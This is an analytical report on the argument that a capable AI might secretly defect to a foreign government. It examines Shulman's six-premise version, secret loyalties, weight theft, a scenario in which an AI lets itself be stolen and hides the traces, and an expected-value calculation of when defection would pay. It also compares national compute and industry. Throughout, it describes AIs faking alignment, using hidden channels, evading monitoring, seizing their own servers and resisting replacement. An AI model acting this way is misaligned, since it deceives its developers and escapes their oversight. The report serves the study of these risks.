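# Would a Highly Capable AI Side with One Country Against Another?

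## What it would mean for an AI to take a country's side

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI think that a sufficiently capable AI could have goals of its own, and that it would side with whichever state could do most for those goals, even against the state that built it. Their claim has no settled name, so this report calls it the "strategic-alignment argument." People who talk about an "AI race" usually assume instead that an American model will work for the United States and a Chinese model for China.

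In a hypothetical case, an American company trains an AI to do research and guard its networks, and the AI does both well. The AI then writes to officials of a rival government through a channel that nobody at the company monitors. It offers them a copy of itself and designs that would bring their country level with the United States. In return, it asks for data centres and robot factories that it would control. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, outlined much the same deal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

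If the company found the letter, it might first say that its AI had turned traitor. That could be right, but the traitor could instead be an employee, paid by the rival government, who had trained the AI to write the letter. Knowing what a model is helps explain why the difference matters and how anyone could tell which had happened.

### How a model is made

A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months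 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal of information.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others, often according to what human raters prefer. This shapes how the model behaves, including most of what a user experiences as its character, such as what it will refuse to do. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but much more human labour, and it is cheap enough that someone other than the original developer can post-train the model again.

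"Compute" means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report, but the finished weights are a file, and whoever has the file and enough compute can run the model. A human defector who crosses a border leaves their old job, but an AI that sends its weights abroad can go on working at home, and its employer may not notice. Data centres can't be copied over the internet, so an AI that wanted more of them would have to get them from somebody, and states are among the few bodies able to supply them on a large scale.

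The AI in the letter case also has to be an agent, meaning a model that developers have connected to other software, such as a web browser and a memory, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A model that only answers questions cannot start a correspondence.

### Misalignment and instrumental goals

A March 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes misalignment as a system pursuing objectives other than those intended. CNAS distinguishes this from compromise by an adversary because misalignment can arise in ordinary training with no enemy involved, and may get worse as systems become more capable.

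Whether an AI is misaligned depends on whose intentions it is supposed to follow. An AI that does exactly what the American government wants is misaligned with the government of North Korea, but this is an ordinary conflict between two states, one of which has a capable AI. The strategic-alignment argument is about an AI that is misaligned with its own developer. In most versions, the AI is also misaligned with the government it sides with, and works with that government only for what it gains by doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, raises both concerns. It argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests, but that an AI whose values are poorly aligned with its programmers' could end up pursuing goals that no human wants.

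Misalignment also comes in degrees. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from another Washington think tank, puts ordinary errors at one end of a spectrum and lasting malign objectives at the other. Models that exploit a loophole, hide information or break one instruction to satisfy another fall in between, and CSIS places the worst current cases there. The AI that wrote the letter would probably belong nearer the malign end. Data centres take months or years to build, so this kind of deal is useful only to a system whose goal lasts that long. In a milder version, an agent ordered to finish a research project by any means could accept foreign chips because it has run out of its own. That would alarm its developer too, but the developer would have set the goal behind it.

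An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to get something else. A student who applies for a visa, for example, usually wants it only so that she can attend the university. On the strategic-alignment argument, an AI would want a partnership with a country in the same way, as a means to another goal. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a fictional AI called Agent-4 follows its developer's principles of honesty and harmlessness "instrumentally, not intrinsically", keeping to them only while they are useful. An AI allied with a country on those terms would stay loyal only until it found a better means to its goal, so the second government would have as much cause for worry as the first.

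Much of this literature is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The letter case requires only an agent that can plan, keep a secret and offer something worth buying. "Superintelligence" has also recently gained a looser political use. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general, which includes today's chatbots.

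### Leaning, loyalty, theft and defection

When someone says that an AI favours another country, they may be describing only a national leaning, which is a measurable tendency of its answers to favour some countries over others. Researchers can test for one by giving the model a short story in which one country's aircraft strays over the border and the other country shoots it down, then asking which country acted more justifiably. They then swap the names and ask again. If the verdict follows the name, the model has a leaning. Such leanings exist, and Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that post-training had moved six of the seven models they tested in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. But a leaning in a model's answers involves no plan, and a model that takes China's side in every border incident might still do nothing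 for China when it has real tools to work with, so researchers have to test its actions separately.

A built-in loyalty goes further, in that someone has trained the AI to serve a particular state or person. The loyalty can be open, as when a defence ministry orders a model for its staff that puts the ministry's interests first. It can also be secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes models that advance the interests of a "principal", possibly an adversary nation-state, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. A companion piece, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that these loyalties range from narrow to broad. A narrowly loyal model might wait for a password and then insert one particular flaw into a piece of code, while a broadly loyal one would examine every conversation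 for a chance to help its principal and use its own judgement about how.

If a built-in loyalty explains the letter, the AI did what the person who trained it intended. Investigators would look for that person and for traces in the training data. They could also rerun the situation with other governments in the rival's place, since a model loyal to one state should treat that state differently from otherwise similar ones. Asking the model is a poor method. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger planted narrow loyalties in small models, and direct questioning never exposed them, even when the auditors knew their general outline.

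An AI's behaviour may not reveal whether anyone intended it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. To an outsider, this looks like deliberately installed loyalty. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's information about its own origins.

Theft doesn't require the model's cooperation. A spy copies the weights, and a foreign laboratory runs them on its own chips and does some post-training to suit its purposes. The model works for another state because that state controls the computers, and it would have worked for a third state for the same reason. Even without the weights, a foreign laboratory can get part of the benefit through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence in these cases is typical of espionage: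 intrusion records, unexplained transfers of data, and a foreign model that resembles a domestic one too closely.

The argument predicts strategic defection, in which an AI leaves or betrays those who run it and works with another state because doing so serves the AI's own goals. Defection can look just like theft. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario written with help from Kokotajlo's team, contains one theft and one defection. In early 2027 Chinese hackers steal a model named Agent-2 from an American company, and Agent-2 plays no part in it. That October they take Agent-4 by a similar method. Agent-4, which does much of the company's security work and expects the company to shut it down, had already decided to let the next attempt succeed. It covers the tracks, and the hackers do not know that they had help. An investigator who knew only that the weights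 had turned up in China would call both episodes theft. The second is defection because of Agent-4's conduct before and during the break-in, and its reason for acting that way. The ally Agent-4 has in mind is China's leading AI model, and the Chinese government is more of a host, so it is not obvious that Agent-4 has taken China's side in any sense that Beijing would welcome.

To establish that an AI defected, someone would have to show that the AI itself acted, that nobody had trained or told it to, and that the act served a goal it already had. The last is the hardest to show. One way to test it is to vary what the AI is offered. An AI with a built-in loyalty to a government should help that government even when it gains nothing by doing so, and should turn down better offers from others. A strategic defector should take the best offer, staying with its developer if the rival offers fewer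 chips than the developer already provides, and switching to a third country if that country offers more than both.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper about how writing on AI affects the models that learn from it, includes a passage in which a lecturer explains why an AI declined a foreign government's offer of resources. The lecturer says the deal might lead to coercion, distort the AI's mission and make it a pawn in a contest among states, but doesn't say that the AI owes anything to its own country. The passage is not a test of how an AI would behave, but even a real refusal on such grounds would be poor evidence of patriotism, because the AI might refuse its home government for the same reasons.

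A single transcript, even from a laboratory test, will rarely be enough to show whether a model is loyal or has defected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that refuses a foreign offer in an experiment may therefore have done so only because it recognised the test, and one that accepts may be playing along with what it takes to be fiction. CNAS also points out that a model an adversary has tampered with can behave much like one that went wrong by itself.

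### Why the question arises now

The United States and China are competing over AI while trying to agree on limits to its use. According to the US Treasury secretary, their presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. So an AI looking for a patron would find two large powers that distrust each other and both want better AI.

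Meanwhile, agents have become able to do long pieces of work. The research organisation METR measures this by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that an agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours. METR published its next set of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, although the models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement. These times measure the tasks' difficulty, and an agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

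The strategic-alignment argument has no founding paper. Shulman's interview contains perhaps the most direct statement of it, and the scenario about Agent-4 presents it as a story in which the AI eventually offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. *AI 2027* is closely related and has a far larger audience. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including the US vice president. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other against the humans on both sides, rather than switching countries.

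Much of the rest of the discussion is on online forums, where it is easy to confuse the argument with a different one. One example is the thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most tasks.) The thread assumes, for the sake of discussion, that such an AI will be aligned with the national interest of a great power, and asks which power the rest of the world should prefer. The strategic-alignment argument rejects that assumption.

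## The argument that a capable AI would change sides

Shulman described his version of the deal in June 2023, about 37 minutes into his interview with Patel. He imagined a world in which the United States and its allies lead in AI, the great powers distrust each other too much to take proper precautions, and some AIs have escaped their developers' control. These AIs write to governments that have fallen behind. Shulman named North Korea, which he described as being on bad terms with the rest of the world, and then China and Russia. The AIs ask for physical infrastructure and workers so that they can build robots or server farms under their own control. In return, they offer technology that would give these governments a chance to catch up.

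Shulman expected trust to be a problem and suggested two ways around it. The AIs could immediately hand over something whose value the government can check for itself. They could also point out that if this government refuses, the leading powers will pull further ahead, or someone else will take the deal. He thought the AIs would have a lot to offer, because a frontier AI carries intellectual property "maybe worth as much as the planet."

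He thought a different scenario, which he called the central case, was more likely. In it, the AIs take over the servers they already run on and tell nobody. People go on building chips, data centres and robots, believing all is well, until the machines stop taking orders. An AI in that position has little need for a foreign government's help. The deal is for AIs that can't wait, perhaps because their developer is about to replace them with a newer model, or because a rival AI might move first. When Patel asked how likely a forcible AI takeover was by any route, Shulman said one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He gave no figure for the foreign deal.

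### Six premises

Shulman was speaking informally, but his argument consists of six claims. An AI would make this kind of deal only if all six were true.

1. The AI has goals of its own, which differ from its developer's.
2. It needs physical resources to achieve them, and can't easily get those resources where it is.
3. It has something to sell that a foreign government wants.
4. It can contact that government without its developer noticing.
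5. The government accepts.
6. The AI expects the government to keep its side of the deal.

Shulman did not defend premise 1 in this part of the interview, because Patel had begun by asking him to suppose that alignment had failed. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky likewise asked readers to accept that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and put off explaining why. So both describe what an AI might do with hostile goals without giving a reason to expect it to have them. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that it is hard to be very confident either that AIs seeking power against their developers' wishes pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

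The usual argument for premise 2 is that resources help with almost any goal. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that more compute would let a misaligned AI run many copies of itself, run them faster and train new AIs. Automated factories, laboratories and power grids would suit it better than ones that need human workers, because it could control them more easily. But Carlsmith notes that such an AI might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. An AI that can earn money at home may also be able to rent data centres there, but premise 2 requires it to need resources that only somebody abroad can supply.

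An AI could also be too capable for premise 2 to hold. Donald Hobson, commenting on an earlier essay by Shulman and Mark Xu, objected to treating resources as things an agent either has or lacks. A company's money can stay in its name while someone else benefits, and an AI might persuade commanders to use their weapons as it wants while they believe the idea was theirs. An AI that could do this would not need to trade with a government for anything. The argument therefore applies best to an AI in a middle range of capability, which can plan a betrayal and keep it secret but can't take what it wants outright.

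### What the AI would have to sell

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman 2021), the essay Hobson was criticising, is the most careful treatment of premise 3. Xu wrote it from interviews with Shulman, two years before the podcast. In the essay's scenario, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha still has between a hundred and a million times more resources than the escaped copy, so it is not obvious how Alice could compete.

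The answer compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million of his own, one ten-thousandth of what the fund has. But he also knows the fund's trading strategies, which account for much of its value, so he may be taking something closer to 10% of that value with him. Similarly, Alpha's value lies largely in Alice's own weights, which Alice has.

Xu and Shulman then estimate what a competitor, Beta, would pay. They assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta wins between 10% and 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion. Ben Pace raised a more serious problem in the comments. Two companies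 selling the same software can undercut each other until hardly any profit is left, so the second copy might be worth far less than half as much as the first. Xu replied that he was unsure what would happen in that case.

Pace's objection is weaker when the buyer is a state. A government that wants Alice to design weapons or run its factories isn't planning to sell access to the public, and doesn't much care what the American company charges. But a government also has ways of getting a model that a law-abiding company lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing American advances to stay only a year or two behind. A country that can do this will pay an AI only for the year or two it would save, so the AI's best customer would be a government that badly wants the technology and is poor at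 stealing it.

### Making contact and finding a taker

Shulman thinks secret messages between AIs trying to coordinate are hard to prevent. He mentions encryption and information hidden in public web pages and scientific papers. Writing to a foreign ministry is harder, because officials there are not expecting a message and would have to recognise one. They would also need some reason to think it came from an AI rather than a crank or an American intelligence officer.

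The AI would also have trouble knowing whether a friendly reply from Pyongyang was real. Shulman expects developers to stage situations in which an AI seems to have a chance to betray them, and to watch what it does, so the AI's own developer might have written the reply. He also stresses that while people still control the AI's training, it must keep producing whatever they rate most highly, including, if they ask, good plans for suppressing an AI revolt. No human conspirators have had to work under that condition, and it is one of his main reasons for putting the chance of a takeover at a quarter or a fifth instead of higher.

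On premise 5, Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. China at least has grounds for refusing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that an American superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China too, which would be no better for Beijing than American dominance. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* gave a similar warning in November 2026, saying that AI might come to pursue unexpected aims and that humanity might not survive the result. Matt Sheehan said that no Chinese outlet of such standing had described this danger in stronger terms. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

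The IAPS comparison also suggests that officials in Beijing might accept a deal with the AI if they came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage over them. Both options would look disastrous, but the deal might look like the one with some chance of a good outcome. A government that felt reasonably safe from Washington would have much more to lose by accepting, which is why Shulman's argument relies so heavily on distrust between the great powers.

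Premise 6 concerns what happens after the deal is made. In *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, James Miller suggests that an AI might keep its promises to human allies because it wanted a reputation for treating its friends well. A government could have the same motive for keeping its promises to an AI, but reputations depend on other people finding out, and both sides would be trying to keep this deal secret.

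### Which country the AI would choose

In the example of Alice, Xu and Shulman give two reasons why Beta might be able to do more with the model than Alpha. Beta might be in a country that export controls had cut off from Alpha's technology, or it might already own robots, chip factories or a workforce to supervise the AI. A single company could have both advantages, but an AI choosing among countries can find that one country has the first and another has the second.

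If the AI looks for the state with the most to gain from its help, it should go to the one that is furthest behind. This version of the argument is closest to what Shulman said to Patel, and it is why North Korea was his first example. An isolated government with no hope of catching up by itself might promise an AI almost anything. But a country in that position usually has little electricity and few factories, so even a large share of what it owns may be worth less than what the AI could get elsewhere.

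Karnofsky's essay gives a reason to take such a country seriously anyway. He thinks AIs planning a takeover would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without being shut down, and that a fairly modest amount could be enough to start with. Most of the helpers he has in mind are private people who rent buildings and servers for the AIs, but he also mentions a deal with some government to help defend some territory. North Korea might suit an AI looking for this kind of shelter because it has nuclear weapons, and the AI might care more about whether anyone would dare to attack the country than about how much steel it produces.

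An AI that wants to build robots quickly should instead choose the state with the largest industrial base, which today would be China. Miller imagines several groups of AIs that each fear another will move first, and a group in that situation would want factories that already exist. However, it is hard to find anyone who says outright that an AI would choose China for its factories. Shulman comes nearest, but he lists China among the countries that are behind and might want to catch up, and doesn't mention its industry. Astral Codex Ten describes Chinese leaders as content to trail in compute and models for some years while they put less advanced AI into humanoid robots, drones and missile targeting. That would make China attractive to an AI that needs robots, but the passage is about how China might win a race, not which country an AI would choose.

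China is behind the United States in AI but ahead of it in manufacturing, so an AI might approach China for either reason. A choice between North Korea and Japan would better show which reason mattered. Japan has far more industry, but it is an American ally with less need for desperate measures to catch up, and its officials would probably report the AI's offer to the US government. If the AI approached Japan anyway, that would strongly suggest it wanted factories.

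Alexey Turchin thinks the AI's best partner is probably whoever already runs it. In a forum note, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, he argues that an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these tasks interfere with one another. Large training runs and hardware purchases attract attention, but an AI that avoids them to stay hidden falls behind AIs with ample compute. He compares such an AI to a start-up that has to conceal its owner and its purpose. One commenter replied that training runs are easy to keep secret, and that outsiders don't know the details of those at several smaller laboratories. Turchin partly agreed, but said that the companies supplying the data centres presumably know who their customers are.

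According to Turchin, the escaped AI's main competitor is an AI that never escapes. It pretends to be fully aligned with the owner of a large AI company, who also wants power, and the two help each other get it. Turchin calls this "tactical alignment." The AI would eventually dispose of the owner, though perhaps not for millions of years. He thinks that if the government nationalised the company, the AI would in effect take over the state, including its nuclear weapons.

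The AI Turchin describes is as disloyal as Shulman's, but it stays in the country that built it. An American AI would keep working for Americans as long as that was the quickest way to power, so its choice of country would not show that it was disloyal. A record of apparent loyalty is therefore weak evidence against the strategic-alignment argument, and weaker still if the home country offers the AI more than any rival could.

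### When changing sides would pay

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that, measured by the AI's own goals, staying put is worth 10 units and a foreign partnership is worth 40. To get the 40, the AI needs the foreign government to accept, the contact to stay secret and the government to honour the deal. If any of these fails, the AI gets nothing. The expected value of trying is then 40 multiplied by the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

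With chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.15 and the attempt is worth 6, so the AI should stay. If each chance is 0.8, the product is about 0.51 and the attempt is worth about 20, so the AI should make it. The break-even product is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25, which means a chance of about 0.63 at each of the three steps if the chances are equal. The table shows three more cases.

| Case | Accepted | Secret | Honoured | Partnership worth | Value of trying | Value of staying |
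|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful deal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Promising deal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 | about 20 | 10 |
| Eager but poor partner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Doubtful deal, AI facing replacement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| Promising deal, AI secretly in control at home | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 | about 20 | 30 |

The idea that an AI would side with the state furthest behind is harder to defend if that state is poor. Desperation can at most make a government certain to accept a partnership, and it doesn't produce any more electricity. The AI would choose such a country only if the country were much safer than the others or offered something besides industry, such as Karnofsky's protected headquarters.

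The last two cases use the same deals as the first two but have the opposite outcomes, because the AI's prospects at home have changed. An AI that expects to be replaced next month has little to lose and may accept an offer that is unlikely to succeed. One that has secretly gained control of its own servers should turn down even a good offer, as in Shulman's central case. Premise 2 therefore matters a great deal, and the developer has some influence over it. The developer could make a foreign offer less tempting by improving the AI's position at home, without doing anything about the foreign government.

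The example understates the value of changing sides, because an AI can send a copy abroad and keep working where it is. If the foreign government refuses or cheats and the developer never finds out, the AI still has its original 10. It loses everything only if it is exposed. In the doubtful deal, with a 0.5 chance of secrecy, the AI keeps its 10 half the time, which is worth 5, and the chance of a partnership adds the same 6 as before. The total is 11, slightly more than staying quiet. Once copying is possible, a refusal or a broken promise does much less damage to the AI, and the chance of getting caught matters most. Premise 4 is also the premise a developer can do most about, by watching what its models send out and setting up false offers.

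All of this assumes that the AI would gamble whenever the average result is better, which isn't true for many goals. If four times the resources were only twice as useful to the AI, the break-even product in the original example would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and even the promising deal would barely be worth trying. An AI with a modest goal that it could achieve on its developer's own machines would have no reason to take the risk.

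The arithmetic also depends on premise 1, because the units measure what the AI itself wants. An AI that wanted only to do what its developer intended would put no value on a secret partnership with another government, no matter how many data centres that government offered.

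## Compute, electricity and factories: what each country could offer

In that example, a foreign partnership was worth 40 units by assumption. A real government can offer only what it has or can build, and the two largest powers have very different resources. The United States has most of the world's AI chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more factory robots than all other countries together.

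### What each country has

According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them wired together. Segal's figures came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Its newer estimate, made from customs records and reported in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

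China's share may not have fallen, since the older figure counted clusters that Epoch could identify, while the newer one is based on chip shipments. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11%, measured by the power the chips draw, and assumes it will rise to 15% by 2031. The 11% figure also comes from Epoch's data, so it is not an independent check. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data too, warned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

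SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from an American think tank, reports that China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022 and the United States 4,439. The gap has probably widened since. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, says that China builds more new generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. He also puts China's share of the world's industrial robot installations at 54%, but that figure is now out of date. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts the share at 59% for 2025.

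| Resource | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% together | Epoch AI |
| AI chips from the leading designer, 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) |
| Electricity generated, 2022 | 4,439 TWh | about 8,950 TWh | no comparable figure | SCSP |
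| New generating capacity each year | under half of the world total, together with all the others | over half | see United States | Graylin |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | almost 38,500 | 354,000 | Japan 36,219; South Korea 30,000; Germany under 25,000; India almost 10,500 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Manufacturing output, by value | about a sixth | over a quarter | Japan and Germany about a twentieth each | rough shares, early 2020s |

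The number of chips understates the American lead, because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful than Huawei's. Epoch AI measures both companies' output in "H100-equivalents", based on the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By that measure, Nvidia will produce 23 million this year and Huawei 880,000, less than 4% as many.

Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor that repeat a few movements, so an AI could not send 354,000 of them to build a power station. The number of robots is better evidence of how automated a country's factories already are. Chinese manufacturers also supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025.

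### Chips in one country, factories in another

On these figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, while China installs about nine times as many robots. Which country an AI should prefer depends on how much it needs compute and how much it needs robots.

One simple way to score a country's attractiveness to the AI is to multiply its compute by its robot installations, giving each an exponent that reflects how much the AI needs it. The two exponents add up to 1. With 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for robots, the United States scores about 1.3 times as high as China. If the exponents are swapped, China scores about 1.7 times as high as the United States. The two countries tie when the exponent for compute is roughly 0.53. The formula is crude, and it compares chips accumulated since 2022 with a single year's robot installations, but it suggests that we can't tell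 which country would be more attractive without knowing what the AI is trying to do.

The formula also treats the AI as having to choose one country and give up the other, but an AI that can copy itself doesn't have to choose. An American model would gain from China whatever it lacked at home, which is more likely to be factories than compute. A Chinese model would have plenty of industry around it but few good chips. If the strategic-alignment argument is right, Beijing has to worry about its AIs approaching Washington, which gets much less attention than the reverse.

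National totals also exaggerate what a government could hand over. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute. The US government would have to buy, borrow or seize that compute before it could promise it to anyone. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activities that a country's companies own and activities that take place on its soil. A government doesn't necessarily control either kind. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies hold one.

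Beijing can probably deliver more of what lies inside its borders. Segal thinks there is little question that the Communist Party commands the country's technology firms. Graylin describes those firms as fierce commercial rivals with considerable independence, but agrees that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. A secret bargain with a superintelligent AI would presumably be such a case.

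### Why no country owns the whole chip supply chain

An AI that wanted a lasting supply of chips would need more than one friendly government. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions, and conclude that any single country would struggle to fill them all.

A typical leading chip is designed by an American company such as Nvidia. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and many chemicals and tools from Japan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor supply it with data quickly enough to keep it working. The leading suppliers of that memory are South Korean. TSMC usually also joins the memory and processor together, a step called packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks wafers, memory and packaging separately because a shortage of any of them can delay production.

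Huawei's experience shows how hard it is for a country to do without some of these suppliers. Epoch AI reports that engineers who took apart the company's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled the foreign parts, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will make that year, it would reach only about 11%. Its main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

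An AI might be able to help with this. If it knew how to build a better lithography machine, that knowledge might be worth more to China than any amount of finished software. But building the machine would still take precision parts, a factory to assemble them and many months of testing, and in the meantime China would be giving up computing power that it doesn't have much of.

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan each supply something that both superpowers need, so they look like useful allies for an AI. But a country that makes an essential part can stop others from making chips without being able to make them by itself. TSMC's factories in Taiwan, for example, rely on machines from the Netherlands, which has no comparable factory of its own. These smaller countries also aren't entirely free to choose whom they supply. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that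 Washington drew Japan and the Netherlands into its chip controls against their wishes.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks these "middle powers" should use their position while they can. It suggests that they offer to help the United States compete with China in return for access to the best American AI, and be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses. They could also demand kill switches that would let them disable American data centres if the United States broke its word. If that failed, they could press for a superintelligence built to refuse any order to attack or dominate them.

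This is a plan for bargaining between governments, and its AI would have a limited built-in loyalty, to a promise rather than to a state. But the plan would matter to an AI looking for a partner, because an American system that relied on Taiwanese chips could lose its chip supply or its data centres if its owners fell out with their allies. One reader of the proposal doubted that most middle powers could build many large data centres, and Segal wonders whether their hopes of AI independence are realistic. An AI might therefore want to stay on good terms with several middle powers without finding any of them worth defecting to.

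### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It also restricts sales of the machines for making them and, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, limits Chinese companies' use of chip factories abroad. Until recently, though, Chinese companies could often rent the chips they couldn't buy. Epoch AI noted in April that the rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use data centres outside China.

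A US rule has restricted remote access to GPU chips since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

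The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 H100 chips provide and far less than it takes to train a leading model. The rule counts data centres that run as a single system together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

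Russia and North Korea are also under a US arms embargo, so the rule covers every government that Shulman mentioned in his interview. None of them can now easily offer an AI a large block of rented American chips in Malaysia. This may be less of a loss to the AI than it seems, because the owner of a rented data centre can switch it off, and the AIs in Shulman's account want computers that they control.

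The same rule formally removed a separate export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of a framework, which the Trump administration then announced it wouldn't enforce. Export rules now deal mainly with chips and much less with weights, although an AI might be able to send weights abroad by itself and can't do so with chips.

Smugglers also get around export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. A government with smuggling routes like these could promise an AI more hardware than its official purchases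 suggest, but would have trouble promising a steady supply.

Beijing also limits its own supply of advanced chips. President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better chip than Huawei can make. Analysts quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) criticised the decision for giving away an American advantage. But the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying, and Graylin, citing remarks by the US commerce secretary, wrote in the spring that China seemed to have bought none. If Chinese leaders would rather do without American chips than depend on them, they may feel the same about depending on an American AI.

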